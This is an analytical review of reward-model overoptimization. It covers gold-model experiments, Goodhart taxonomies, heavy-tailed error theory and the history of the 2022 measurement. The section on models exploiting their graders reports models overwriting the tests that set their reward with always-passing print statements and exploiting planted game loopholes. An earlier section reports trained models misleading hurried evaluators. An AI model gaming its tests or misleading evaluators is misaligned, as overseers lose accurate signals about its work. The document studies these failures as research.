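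Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Evaluators weren't being careless, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540). When the researchers trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often, which points to the flawed reward as the cause rather than PPO. The study's main weakness is its time limits. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too many to read closely in three minutes. Evaluators with more time or expertise might not be fooled as often, although developers also collect much of their feedback from people in a hurry.

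The study compares the start of training with the end, so it provides no curve. A gold model that reproduced the evaluators' verdicts exactly would have recorded an improvement in every row of the table. Checking the reward against evaluators' verdicts on ordinary outputs would not have given much warning either, because the two-test reward correlated with those verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as the verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

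### Whether a gold model can stand for people

The practical reasons to use a gold model are still its speed and low cost. Even in an experiment meant to be more realistic, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used GPT-4o instead of people to compare snapshots of the policy.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes human judgment as a very large reward model that no trained model can fully reproduce. By this analogy, a small proxy imitating a large gold model is a scaled-down version of a large proxy imitating people. The gold model, whether or not its judgments are good, then only has to be too complex for the proxy to copy fully, and the experiment measures what happens when the copy is imperfect.

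The analogy has some support. In 2020, two years before the gold-model experiment, human judges found that summaries improved and then got worse as optimization increased. GPT-4's ratings of the policies of Rafailov and colleagues followed the same pattern, even though people had supplied the training labels. The rise and fall therefore can't be just a by-product of using the same model to supply the training labels and judge the results. Neither result shows that the peak comes at the same distance for people as for a gold model.

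The main reason to doubt the distances is that the gold model and the proxy share errors. The proxy learns the gold model's mistakes, so a policy that exploits them also raises its gold score. Suppose the gold score equals the true value plus an error, and the proxy equals the gold score plus a further error, where the true value and both errors are independent and normal with variance 1. An output that scores 3 points above average on the proxy then has an expected gold score 2 points above average and an expected true value 1 point above average. The experimenter records a shortfall of 1 point when the real shortfall is 2.

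Gao and colleagues listed correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer. Eisenstein and colleagues found evidence of this problem. Their T5 judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models under test, so they repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a Google model that had not been trained on those data. They found more exploitation with PaLM 2 as the judge, and win rates fell as the KL divergence grew. They made a similar criticism of Anthropic's split-data test, where the two reward models shared their pretraining data. The gold and proxy models in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiment are even more closely linked, because the gold model generated the proxies' training labels and has the same architecture. PaLM 2 has its own biases, so the comparison shows that the choice of judge matters, but not which judge is closer to human judgment.

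Candidate gold models also differ widely in how well they predict human choices. *DualEval* (2026) checked two reward models against human votes in four domains. The better one picked the human winner 72% to 88% of the time, and the other 57% to 71%. The second model's 57% was for programming questions, and it is barely better than chance. An experiment that used this model as the gold model would probably still produce a tidy curve, but we could learn almost nothing from it about what programmers want. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, make the general point that replacing human annotators with an AI judge passes that judge's blind spots on to the training signal.

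A study from October 2026 comes closer to a human check. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They shifted probability gradually towards the items with high proxy scores and tracked the average human rating. For small shifts, the mathematics gives a gain of

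A·d + B·d²

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. This is the 2022 formula for best-of-n, with α = A and β = −B. The first coefficient equals √2 times the correlation between proxy and human ratings, times the standard deviation of the human ratings. With a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the curve starts with a slope of 0.71, half of the maximum possible for a perfect proxy. The second coefficient depends mostly on whether items with extreme proxy scores are better or worse than average.

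Choi and colleagues estimated both coefficients from 30% of the items and predicted the human gain on the rest. Adding the second term made the predictions more accurate. But they tested KL divergences only up to 0.10 nats, and even best-of-2 reaches 0.19. They also reweighted existing texts, so no policy could exploit a proxy by producing new text. When they trained a policy with DPO, its gain was about half of what the idealized shift would have given, and a reward model scored it. Human ratings therefore support the formula's shape near the starting point, but Choi and colleagues decline to predict a fall.

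Checking the fall with human judges would take a moderate amount of labeling. A researcher could repeat the 2022 experiment, save ten snapshots of the policy from the start to well past the gold peak, and ask people to compare each snapshot's outputs with the initial policy's. With 625 comparisons per snapshot, each win rate would have a standard error of at most 2 percentage points. The 6,250 comparisons would be about a tenth of the number Stiennon and colleagues collected. The labelers would need enough time to check what they read, because hurried labelers might keep approving of a policy that had stopped improving.

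## Whether the fitted coefficients measure the four kinds of failure

Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients in their formulas, α and β, to the 2018 taxonomy. The proxy score rises faster than the gold score from the start, and they interpret the gap between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They attribute most of β, which bends the gold curve down, to extremal Goodhart. They expect causal failures to look like regressional ones in their data, and they expect no adversarial failures because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy.

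The formulas describe only the shape of a curve, and several mechanisms can produce the same shape, so the two fitted numbers may not show what is wrong with a reward model. If this reading of the coefficients is right, a developer could respond to a large gap at the start by making the scores less noisy, and to a large β by adding training data that covers more unusual outputs.

### What independent noise can do

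Suppose the proxy score P equals the gold score G plus noise Z that is independent of G. If both are normal, Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold score at a proxy score of p is

E[G | P = p] = E[G] + (p − E[G] − E[Z]) · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(Z))

This holds because G and P are jointly normal, so the expected value of one is a linear function of the other. The fraction at the end lies between 0 and 1, so the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score, but more slowly. The paper proves that nearly the same formula holds for noise with other distributions if its range is narrow enough.

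A short calculation shows why the range matters. For normal gold scores and any independent noise, the slope of the expected gold score is

1 − Var(Z | P = p) / Var(G)

where Var(Z | P = p) is the uncertainty about the noise that remains once the proxy score is known. The gold score can fall only where that uncertainty exceeds the variance of the gold scores themselves. With normal noise it never does. With the ±10 noise in Demski and Garrabrant's example, a proxy score of 0 leaves a variance of 100 against a gold variance of 1, so the expected gold score drops steeply there.

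Reinforcement learning is even less vulnerable to independent noise. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength λ is proportional to π₀·e^(P/λ). As the penalty weakens, the policy's average gold score changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the two scores among its own outputs:

dE[G] / d(1/λ) = Cov(G, P)

When P = G + Z, the exponential splits into e^(G/λ) · e^(Z/λ). The policy then favors high gold scores and high noise separately, so the two stay independent. The covariance of G and P is therefore the variance of G, which can't be negative. Along this path, the gold score keeps rising under independent noise of any shape, as long as the noise has a thin enough tail for the policy to exist.

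The gold scores in the 2022 experiment fell under both methods, so either the noise had a very heavy tail or the proxies' errors were related to the quality of the outputs.

### What α measures

The gap between the two slopes is a poor measure of noise because it depends on the scale of the proxy scores. If G and Z each have variance 1, the proxy gain is twice the gold gain. Halving every proxy score closes the gap, but the policy still selects just as much noise. The 2022 recalibration, which used ordinary pairs of outputs, does something similar. If a gap remains afterwards, that suggests the calibration fails on optimized outputs, which seems more like extremal Goodhart.

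The gold curve's initial slope is more informative about noise. In Choi and colleagues' formula, this slope is proportional to the correlation between proxy and true score, so a noisier proxy produces a lower slope, whatever the proxy's scale.

For best-of-n, α is the initial slope. For reinforcement learning, it is the average gain per unit of distance at d = 1, so its value depends on the unit of distance. With the invented coefficients α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, for example, measuring distance in units e³ (about 20) times larger gives the same curve an α of zero. Because a change of units can make the reinforcement-learning α zero, it can't represent the amount of noise in a reward model.

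The same problem affects a conclusion about repeated rounds of training. Gao and colleagues predict that k rounds with fresh labels add βd log k to the gold score, and infer that fresh labels do nothing about the failures captured by α. But the predicted curve is

R = d[(α + β log k) − β log d]

Fitting the usual formula to a four-round run would show α rising from 0.6 to 0.88 and β staying at 0.2. Under the paper's mapping, this would imply that fresh labels had reduced the noise and left extremal failures unchanged, which is the opposite inference from the same equation.

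The results on reward-model size raise another doubt. A single α fitted every proxy under reinforcement learning, but α changed with the proxy's size under best-of-n. Both methods used the same proxies, with the same noise in their scores for the initial policy's outputs. For at least one method, α must therefore reflect something besides that noise, such as how the optimizer uses its KL divergence.

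### What β measures

β can be positive even when the proxy has no error. If the gold scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the proxy is perfect, the gain from best-of-n is (n − 1)/(2(n + 1)), which keeps rising towards 0.5 as n grows. Fitting the 2022 best-of-n formula to the gains at n = 4 and n = 1,000 still gives α = 0.46 and β = 0.10.

| n | KL (nats) | Actual gain, perfect proxy | Fitted formula |
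|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.441 | 0.431 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 0.485 | 0.487 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.500 | 0.407 |

The fit is within 0.012 everywhere from n = 4 to n = 1,000, yet it predicts a peak near n = 340 that doesn't exist. Here β reflects the ceiling on scores. The 2022 experiment avoids this mistake because the researchers saw the gold score fall and tested their best-of-n formula up to n = 60,000. But part of their fitted β could still come from the shape of the gold scores.

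Extremal Goodhart also needs a careful definition under best-of-n. Every candidate comes from the initial policy, which also wrote the outputs in the proxy's training data. Best-of-n therefore selects outputs that are rare in the training distribution, while reinforcement learning can produce text that the initial policy would almost never write. The gold score fell under both methods, so leaving the range of the training data can't be the whole explanation unless very rare outputs count as outside that range. Counting them that way is reasonable, but it makes extremal Goodhart hard to distinguish from noise that happens to be worse among high-scoring outputs.

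Gao and colleagues also say that β leads to an unbounded loss in the limit of optimization. This is a property of the formulas, which go to minus infinity as d grows far beyond the range of the data.

### Thin and thick tails

The missing explanation might be heavy-tailed noise, in which huge errors are rare but still likely enough to matter. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes the effect of such noise on training with a KL penalty. It proves that if the initial policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy score and a KL divergence from the initial policy arbitrarily close to zero.

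The proof constructs a policy that raises the probability of scores above some large t to c/t, for a constant c, and scales down the probability of all other scores. Suppose the original policy's chance of a proxy score above t is t⁻³. A new policy that scores above 10,000 once in every thousand outputs raises the average proxy score by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. The other 999 outputs are as good as before, so if the extreme scores are mostly error, true utility barely increases. Raising the 10,000 threshold and lowering the frequency in proportion keeps the 15-point gain and reduces the KL divergence further. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, and a limit on KL divergence can't prevent it.

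With light-tailed scores, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is also independent of the true utility, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises expected utility without bound. Best-of-n is less exposed to heavy tails because it can only choose among the n outputs it has drawn. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for one class of heavy-tailed rewards, the average proxy score under best-of-n can't grow faster than a power of log n.

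To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. One, with 1.4 billion parameters, scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The other, with 7 billion, scored similar random text and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except for the larger model's scores on random text, which were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward.

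Samples of this size give little information about scores rarer than one in ten thousand, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible text. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. But the 2022 data make that unlikely, because heavy-tailed scores would have bent the best-of-n proxy curve upward, and it bent slightly downward.

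Even an error distribution with the right kind of tail would explain only part of the pattern. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate how a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 changes as the proxy score rises, when the proxy adds independent error. With exponential error, the goal improves and then levels off. Past a certain point, a higher proxy score carries no further information about the goal, because adding one point to an exponential error reduces its likelihood by the same factor whatever its size. With power-law error, the goal rises, falls sharply and ends at the average for randomly chosen options. Power-law error therefore produces a peak, but it can't explain Wolf and colleagues' experiment, where gold scores fell below their starting level in the first round.

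### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the 2022 results. They suggest that the proxies' errors depended on utility, because reward models seem light-tailed and, in their theory, light-tailed error is harmless when it is independent of utility. Optimizing a policy toward large errors may also give it features that people dislike.

The simplest dependence is a correlation between goal and error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the two be jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. When the proxy must exceed a high threshold m, the expected goal is approximately

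m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The expected goal is a linear function of the proxy score, so it cannot rise and then fall as the proxy score increases. If the goal varies more than the error, a + c is positive for every possible covariance, and the expected goal keeps rising. If the error varies more and the covariance is negative enough, the expected goal falls from the start.

A turn appears when the spread of the error depends on quality. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose half the answers are correct, and proxy scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for wrong ones. The errors then average zero in both groups, and the proxy ranks a correct answer above a wrong one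 71% of the time.

| Proxy score | Chance that the answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48% |
| 1.8 | 69% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 5 | 12% |

Moderately high scores favor correct answers because their mean is higher, and extreme scores favor wrong answers because their spread is wider. Best-of-n therefore improves accuracy at first and eventually pushes it below 50%. Yano and colleagues estimate the number of samples at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one as

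n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²)]

In the example, this is about 7. If the wrong answers' standard deviation were 1.25 instead of 1.5, it would be about 3,000. The location of the turn is therefore extremely sensitive to this standard deviation, which ordinary accuracy tests barely detect.

This pattern seems common in real reward models. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a model. Correct answers had higher average scores, and wrong answers' scores often had larger variance.

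*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version for normal errors. As the proxy score grows, the expected true value approaches the quality level at which the errors are most spread out. If that level is below average, best-of-n ends up worse than picking at random. In the paper's simulations of such errors, best-of-n fell below random selection in the case with the largest decline. A proxy could rank almost 83% of pairs correctly and still produce a decline.

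However, they found few such failures in public data. Among 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, the only downturns were in code generation. The search covered only 32 answers per prompt, or about 2.5 nats, so it would miss any reward model whose true score turns down only beyond that point.

When the error depends on the goal, a thinner-tailed error can also do more harm than a heavier-tailed one, which reverses the usual result. In a second example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is close to zero, its minimum. Optimizing the proxy drives the goal to that minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is thinner. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a worse case in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, where the error has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thickest for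 the worst outcomes. Optimization then sends the expected goal to minus infinity.

### A fall without noise

Errors aren't needed for a peak either. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and both the proxy and the true reward are linear on it. An optimizer that starts inside the solid moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. As long as the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a face, the optimizer has to move along it, which may lower the true reward.

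A model that can change two behaviors is enough to show this. Let x be its accuracy, which can't exceed 1, and y its flattery, which can't exceed 2. The proxy is x + 0.5y and the true reward is x − 0.4y.

| Point on the path | Accuracy (x) | Flattery (y) | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy reaches its limit | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| End | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |

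In this example, the relationship between proxy and true reward is the same everywhere, and only the available options change. Once accuracy has reached its limit, only flattery can still raise the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of omitted attributes works similarly, but with a curved resource limit instead of flat faces.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small artificial environments with random pairs of rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. They also derived a stopping rule. The proxy's gain per unit of distance drops when the optimizer reaches a face (from 1.12 to 0.5 in the example), and anyone who knows the largest possible angle between the two rewards can calculate when to stop. The rule prevented every fall in their tests but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

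In the 2022 curves, the proxy score kept growing past the peak in the gold score, with no obvious drop in slope. This is only weak evidence against the geometric account, because averaging over many prompts would smooth out sudden turns and KL divergence is a different measure of distance.

The accounts differ in where they say strong optimization ends.

| Account | True score under strong optimization | Can it end below the start? |
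|---|---|---|
| Independent normal error | Keeps rising | No |
| Independent exponential error, bounded goal | Levels off | No |
| Independent power-law error, bounded goal | Rises, then returns to its starting level | No |
| Correlated normal error, smaller variance than the goal | Keeps rising | No |
| Normal error, wider for bad outputs | Can rise, then fall | Yes |
| Heavy-tailed error, largest when the goal is low | Falls to its minimum | Yes |
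| Limits on what the policy can do | May rise, then fall | Yes |

### Separating the mechanisms

One gold curve isn't enough to distinguish the last three rows. Gui, Shao and colleagues show that under best-of-n, the true score at every n depends only on the average true value of outputs at each proxy rank, so any two mechanisms that produce the same averages produce the same gold curve. They also prove that the gold curve can't change direction more often than these averages do. A fall in the curve therefore shows that quality drops somewhere among the highest-ranked outputs, but doesn't identify the cause. Khalaf and colleagues list four possible shapes for the true score under best-of-n, also classifying them by whether they rise or fall rather than by cause.

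Comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning gives a little more information. With normal noise, the gold score depends only on the proxy score, whichever optimizer is used. But best-of-n only selects among finished outputs, while reinforcement learning can write new text and so acts more like an intervention. If a proxy rewards something that doesn't cause quality, reinforcement learning should gain more proxy score for the same gold score. This happened early in the 2022 runs, when reinforcement learning needed a larger proxy increase to match best-of-n. But reinforcement learning later reached a higher peak gold score, which doesn't fit that explanation, so Gao and colleagues were probably right that their data couldn't isolate causal failures, though they were less justified in treating those failures as equivalent to noise.

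With a gold model, researchers can easily test the mapping directly by building proxies with known faults. One proxy could be the gold score plus independent normal noise. Another could equal the gold score for answers of ordinary length and keep rising with length beyond that. Researchers could then fit α and β to both. If the mapping is right, the noise should leave β unchanged. But in theory, for normal gold scores under best-of-n, independent normal noise multiplies the whole gold curve by the correlation between proxy and gold score, which shrinks α and β by the same factor.

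Researchers would have to intervene to tell the kinds of failure apart in an ordinary trained proxy. Averaging many proxies trained on separate sets of comparisons removes independent noise, so any improvement in the gold score estimates the damage that noise did. Training a new proxy on gold labels for outputs from beyond the peak tests whether the old one lacked suitable data. Adding empty padding to answers, as in the length example, tests for a causal failure. The 2022 experiment included none of these tests, and its fitted coefficients can't substitute for them.

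### Models that exploit their graders

In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought models might one day manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that sudden changes in behavior could then break the smooth trends they had measured. Models can now do this, most clearly in programming tasks, where a set of tests is the proxy for the developer's judgment.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in text-based games and tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of them exploited the loopholes more often as the games got harder. Telling the models to obey the rules reduced the exploitation but didn't stop it, so ignorance of the rules can't be the full explanation. When models kept their memory from one game to the next, those that had exploited loopholes tended to do so again.

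Training can also teach this behavior. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two models were trained to write code in an environment where they could overwrite the tests that determined their reward. For about the first 10 training steps, they tried to rewrite the tests and failed. They then went back to solving the problems until about step 25. After that, they replaced the tests with print statements that always passed, and this became their main strategy. A developer who stopped monitoring the training at step 20 would have concluded that the problem had gone away. The same three phases appeared with five random seeds for both models.

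The effect of cheating on real performance varies. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also tracked the true reward, which stopped rising in two models when cheating began and fell in two others.

Whether these are adversarial failures is debatable. Overwriting tests clearly qualifies under the 2022 paper's definition, in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant require a second agent with its own goal, and they classed a teacher who changes the grades directly as a causal case. A model that learned to overwrite tests because training rewarded it may have no goal beyond the reward.

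The closest thing to a fitted law for such behavior is a simulator that predicts its onset. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. They defined the onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs exploited the grader. For each problem, their simulator tracks the probability that the model answers correctly, exploits the grader or does something else. It estimates from a few completed runs how each batch of outputs changes those probabilities, then simulates a training run that has not been carried out.

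Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training setups. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3%. Estimating the median from five real runs of the same setup gave an error of 23.5%, which shows how much the onset varies by chance. A higher rate of exploitation before training didn't always mean an earlier onset. Ordering the problems from easy to hard made exploitation worse. The researchers searched for a better order and delayed the onset by 96.6%.

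These results show that grader exploitation can be partly predictable, at least for two small models and two known loopholes. They don't test the 2022 formulas, because the simulator counts training steps instead of KL divergence and predicts how often a model cheats rather than how much true performance it loses. None of the four studies fits α and β to a model that manipulates its grader.

The design of the 2022 experiment would make such a test difficult even with a much stronger policy, because the policy could only submit text for the proxy to score and could not change the scoring program. To look for a break in the trend, researchers would need to give a capable policy some access to the proxy, keep the gold model out of its reach, and record both scores often enough to catch a change that may take only a few training steps.

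## Why the measurement came in 2022

Manheim and Garrabrant published their taxonomy in March 2018, and Gao and colleagues published their measurement 55 months later, in October 2022. The gold reward model came from InstructGPT, which OpenAI had announced early that year. The timing suggests that researchers had to wait for reward models large enough to stand in for people and supply labels cheaply.

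That explanation is partly right about the 2022 experiment, which used InstructGPT's reward model instead of human judges, who would have cost far more than a single paper could justify. It is wrong if it means that nobody could have measured overoptimization earlier. Researchers had free labels by 2017, a program that judged a language model by 2019 and very large reward models by 2020. They could have run smaller versions of the experiment in each of those years, but nobody did.

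### What human judges would have cost

Gao and colleagues wrote that researchers had often observed overoptimization but had not measured it carefully, because human preference data is expensive. Estimating how often people prefer one policy to another takes many comparisons, and more when the policies differ only slightly. Fitting a curve requires repeating those comparisons for each point.

If people prefer the optimized policy's output about half the time, an estimate from N comparisons has a standard error of √(0.25/N). A standard error of one percentage point therefore requires 2,500 comparisons, and a curve with ten points at that precision requires 25,000. The next table covers the main parts of the 2022 experiment, assuming eight proxy sizes, five additional dataset sizes and four KL penalties.

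| Part of the experiment | Curves | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy sizes, both optimizers | 16 | 400,000 |
| Dataset sizes with every proxy size, best-of-n | 40 | 1,000,000 |
| Dataset sizes with one proxy size, reinforcement learning | 5 | 125,000 |
| Larger policy | 3 | 75,000 |
| KL penalties | 4 | 100,000 |
| Total | 68 | 1,700,000 |

The total of 1.7 million comparisons is 26 times the 64,832 that Stiennon and colleagues collected in 2020. Their training set took thousands of labeler hours. If it took 2,000, the low end of that range, each comparison took almost two minutes, and 1.7 million would take more than 50,000 hours. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the labeling would cost about $1 million.

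Even this would not be precise enough to find where the decline starts. In the earlier example with invented coefficients, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 and falls to 1.16 at n = 60,000. Suppose gold scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 under every policy, and judges always pick the output with the higher gold score. They would then prefer the optimized output to the initial policy's 81.2% of the time at the peak and 79.4% of the time at n = 60,000. With 2,500 comparisons at each point, that difference is only 1.6 times its standard error. Reaching three standard errors would take about 9,000 comparisons per point, which would raise the total to more than six million comparisons and the cost to almost $4 million. A large laboratory could have afforded this but was unlikely to spend that much on one paper.

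A gold model also gives more information per judgment than a human labeler, because it produces a score rather than a choice between outputs. Under the same assumptions, with gold scores for 2,500 outputs at each point, the difference would be about three times its standard error. Each gold score therefore gives as much information as about four human comparisons, even if the labelers never make a mistake.

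The obstacle was the expense of scoring the optimized outputs, not training the proxies. Each new proxy leads to a new policy whose outputs nobody has judged. In the experiment on proxy size, every proxy learned from the same 90,000 comparisons, fewer than the roughly 162,000 that Bai and colleagues had collected from people by April 2022. The table assumes that people would judge only the winners under best-of-n. If people had judged whole pools of 60,000 outputs, as the gold model scored them, 100 prompts would have taken six million judgments.

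Measuring a curve takes fewer comparisons once somebody knows its formula, because fitting α and β to the whole curve pools the evidence from all its points. With only 250 comparisons at each of ten evenly spaced distances, the standard error of β in the invented best-of-n example would be about 0.03, or a sixth of β's value. All 68 curves would then take 170,000 comparisons, close to what Bai and colleagues collected.

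That precision would not have been enough to choose the formula, because the parabola and the logarithmic curve in the earlier example differ by at most 0.06 between n = 4 and n = 1,000, or a little over one percentage point of preference. Cheap scores were therefore most valuable for finding the law, which people could then have checked at a reasonable cost.

### How large the models had to be

Comparing proxy sizes requires a gold model larger than the proxies, because a proxy as large as the gold model, trained on plenty of labels, might copy it so well that there would be no decline to measure. Proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters were barely better than chance. The 2022 experiment could therefore vary proxy size over about ten doublings.

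A smaller gold model would have left a narrower but still useful range of proxy sizes. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. With a gold model of that size, proxies from 3 million parameters up to half the gold model's size would have covered seven doublings. Some of the 2022 results needed only a small proxy. For their main comparison of policies and their reinforcement-learning tests of dataset size, Gao and colleagues used one with 12 million parameters, about a tenth the size of the smallest version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used.

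An experiment that varies the number of labels does not need a large gold model. Ziegler and colleagues replaced human labelers with a sentiment classifier that had six layers with a width of 512, which implies about 19 million parameters apart from its word embeddings. The reward model trained on the classifier's choices was several times larger, because it started from a 124-million-parameter language model, but it still needed tens of thousands of labels to work almost as well as the classifier. Whatever its size, a proxy trained on too few labels makes mistakes that a policy can exploit.

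The starting policy matters too, since best-of-n can only choose among the policy's own answers. GPT-2 summarized poorly. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries by the untuned model on each of their two datasets and found only 6 accurate in each set. A weak policy can still produce an accurate summary for a judge to choose. If every sample had an independent one-in-five chance of being accurate, ten samples would include at least one accurate summary 89% of the time.

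By 2020, reward models were already large enough for the experiment. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. The largest had more than twice as many parameters as the gold model of 2022. A lack of large reward models can therefore explain the delay only up to 2020, unless the experiment had to use general instructions.

### Free labels before the gold model

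Researchers had used programs to generate preference labels for years. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used an oracle that compared clips by their true reward. They cited 2012 work by Wilson and colleagues, who drew synthetic feedback from their own statistical model.

Researchers had already applied similar methods to language. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017) trained translation systems on simulated noisy ratings and reported that the method was robust to the noise. Ziegler and colleagues explain that the underlying reward was BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference translation, and that several error models imitated human raters.

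The translation study had a true score that a program could compute and a corrupted version of that score, but no learned proxy. If each rating has a new random error, the errors average out over training and a policy gains nothing by exploiting them. But a fixed reward model makes the same error whenever it scores the same kind of output, so a policy can learn to produce that kind of output.

The parts of the 2022 experiment therefore arrived over a decade.

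| Part | In use by | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels from a program | 2012 | Wilson and colleagues |
| A policy trained on a frozen reward model, with the true score recorded | November 2018 | Atari |
| A fixed model judging a language model, with its score plotted against KL divergence | September 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues |
| Scaling laws fitted to language models | January 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues |
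| Reward models with up to 13 billion parameters, and the KL formula for best-of-n | 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues |
| One pool of outputs for every n, and a second reward model in place of people | December 2021 | *WebGPT* |
| A reward model for general instructions | Early 2022 | InstructGPT |

Only the last of these became public as late as 2022, and OpenAI's own researchers must have had it before the announcement.

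### An experiment for 2019

Ziegler and colleagues came closest to an early measurement. They had a language model, a classifier that defined the true score, and reward models that learned from the classifier's choices. They also plotted the classifier's score against KL divergence to see how much reward a policy could gain at each level of divergence.

They could even hold a policy at a chosen distance. Runs with the same KL penalty sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. The researchers therefore adjusted the penalty strength λ during training:

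new λ = λ · (1 + 0.1e), where e = (KL − target) / target, kept between −0.2 and 0.2

When the policy is 20% or more beyond its target, each update raises the penalty by 2%, which pulls the policy back. When the policy falls short of the target, the penalty weakens. Running this method with a series of targets would give the points for an overoptimization curve.

Ziegler and colleagues had also done most of the work for a best-of-n curve. To estimate the highest possible reward at each distance, they generated many continuations for a prompt, scored them with the classifier and gave more weight to the high-scoring ones. If they had also ranked those continuations with a learned reward model, they could have seen how the classifier's score changed as n grew.

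In 2019, the researchers could have trained proxies of several sizes on between 1,000 and 60,000 of the classifier's choices. They could then have frozen each proxy, trained policies against it at targets from 2 to 64 nats, and averaged the classifier's scores. Nobody would have had to label anything. Computing power was probably not a serious limit, since the published experiment used five random seeds for each of its learning curves.

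The true score might not have declined in every version of this experiment. Ziegler and colleagues noted that language models can learn to classify sentiment from very few examples, so a proxy trained on 60,000 choices could have followed the classifier closely enough for the true score to keep rising at every distance tested. A decline would have been more likely with smaller datasets or smaller proxies.

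Researchers would also have learned little from the results about reward models for general use. The policy wrote only 24 tokens at a time, and the classifier was a poor definition of good writing. Optimizing it without a KL penalty would have led to incoherent text, and its score could still have kept rising. The location of any peak and the rate at which β fell with proxy size would have been specific to one sentiment classifier.

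Ziegler and colleagues had already trained a broader judge, a reward model based on 60,000 human choices between summaries. Using it as the gold model would have made the task harder, but its labelers had rewarded copying, so a high gold score would mostly have reflected copied sentences. Either version could still have tested whether the true score follows a smooth curve and whether a formula fitted near the start predicts the rest, but not whether the same formula holds for a model that follows instructions.

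### From 2020 to 2022

Stiennon and colleagues could have run a close copy of the 2022 experiment in 2020, with summaries in place of instructions. They had a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model that could have served as the gold model and a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to optimize. They had already worked out the KL divergence for best-of-n and sampled as many as 2,048 summaries per post. Their largest policy took about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning. If compute is proportional to model size, the smaller policy would take about 60 GPU-days, and training it against eight different proxies would take about 500, roughly as much as one and a half runs with the large policy.

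"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) noted that it was unclear how far one could optimize against a reward model before its evaluations became useless. The researchers cared about human judgment and had access to trained labelers, so they tested this by having people judge the summaries, which gave them a curve with only a few points.

Fitting scaling laws was still a new practice. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which found that a language model's prediction error falls along a simple curve as the model, its data and the computation used to train it grow. The method is to train a family of models, fit a formula to the results and test it on larger cases. Stiennon and colleagues had applied part of this approach to reward models by measuring the gain in accuracy from each doubling of size or data, but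 they did not apply it to what happens when a reward model is optimized against.

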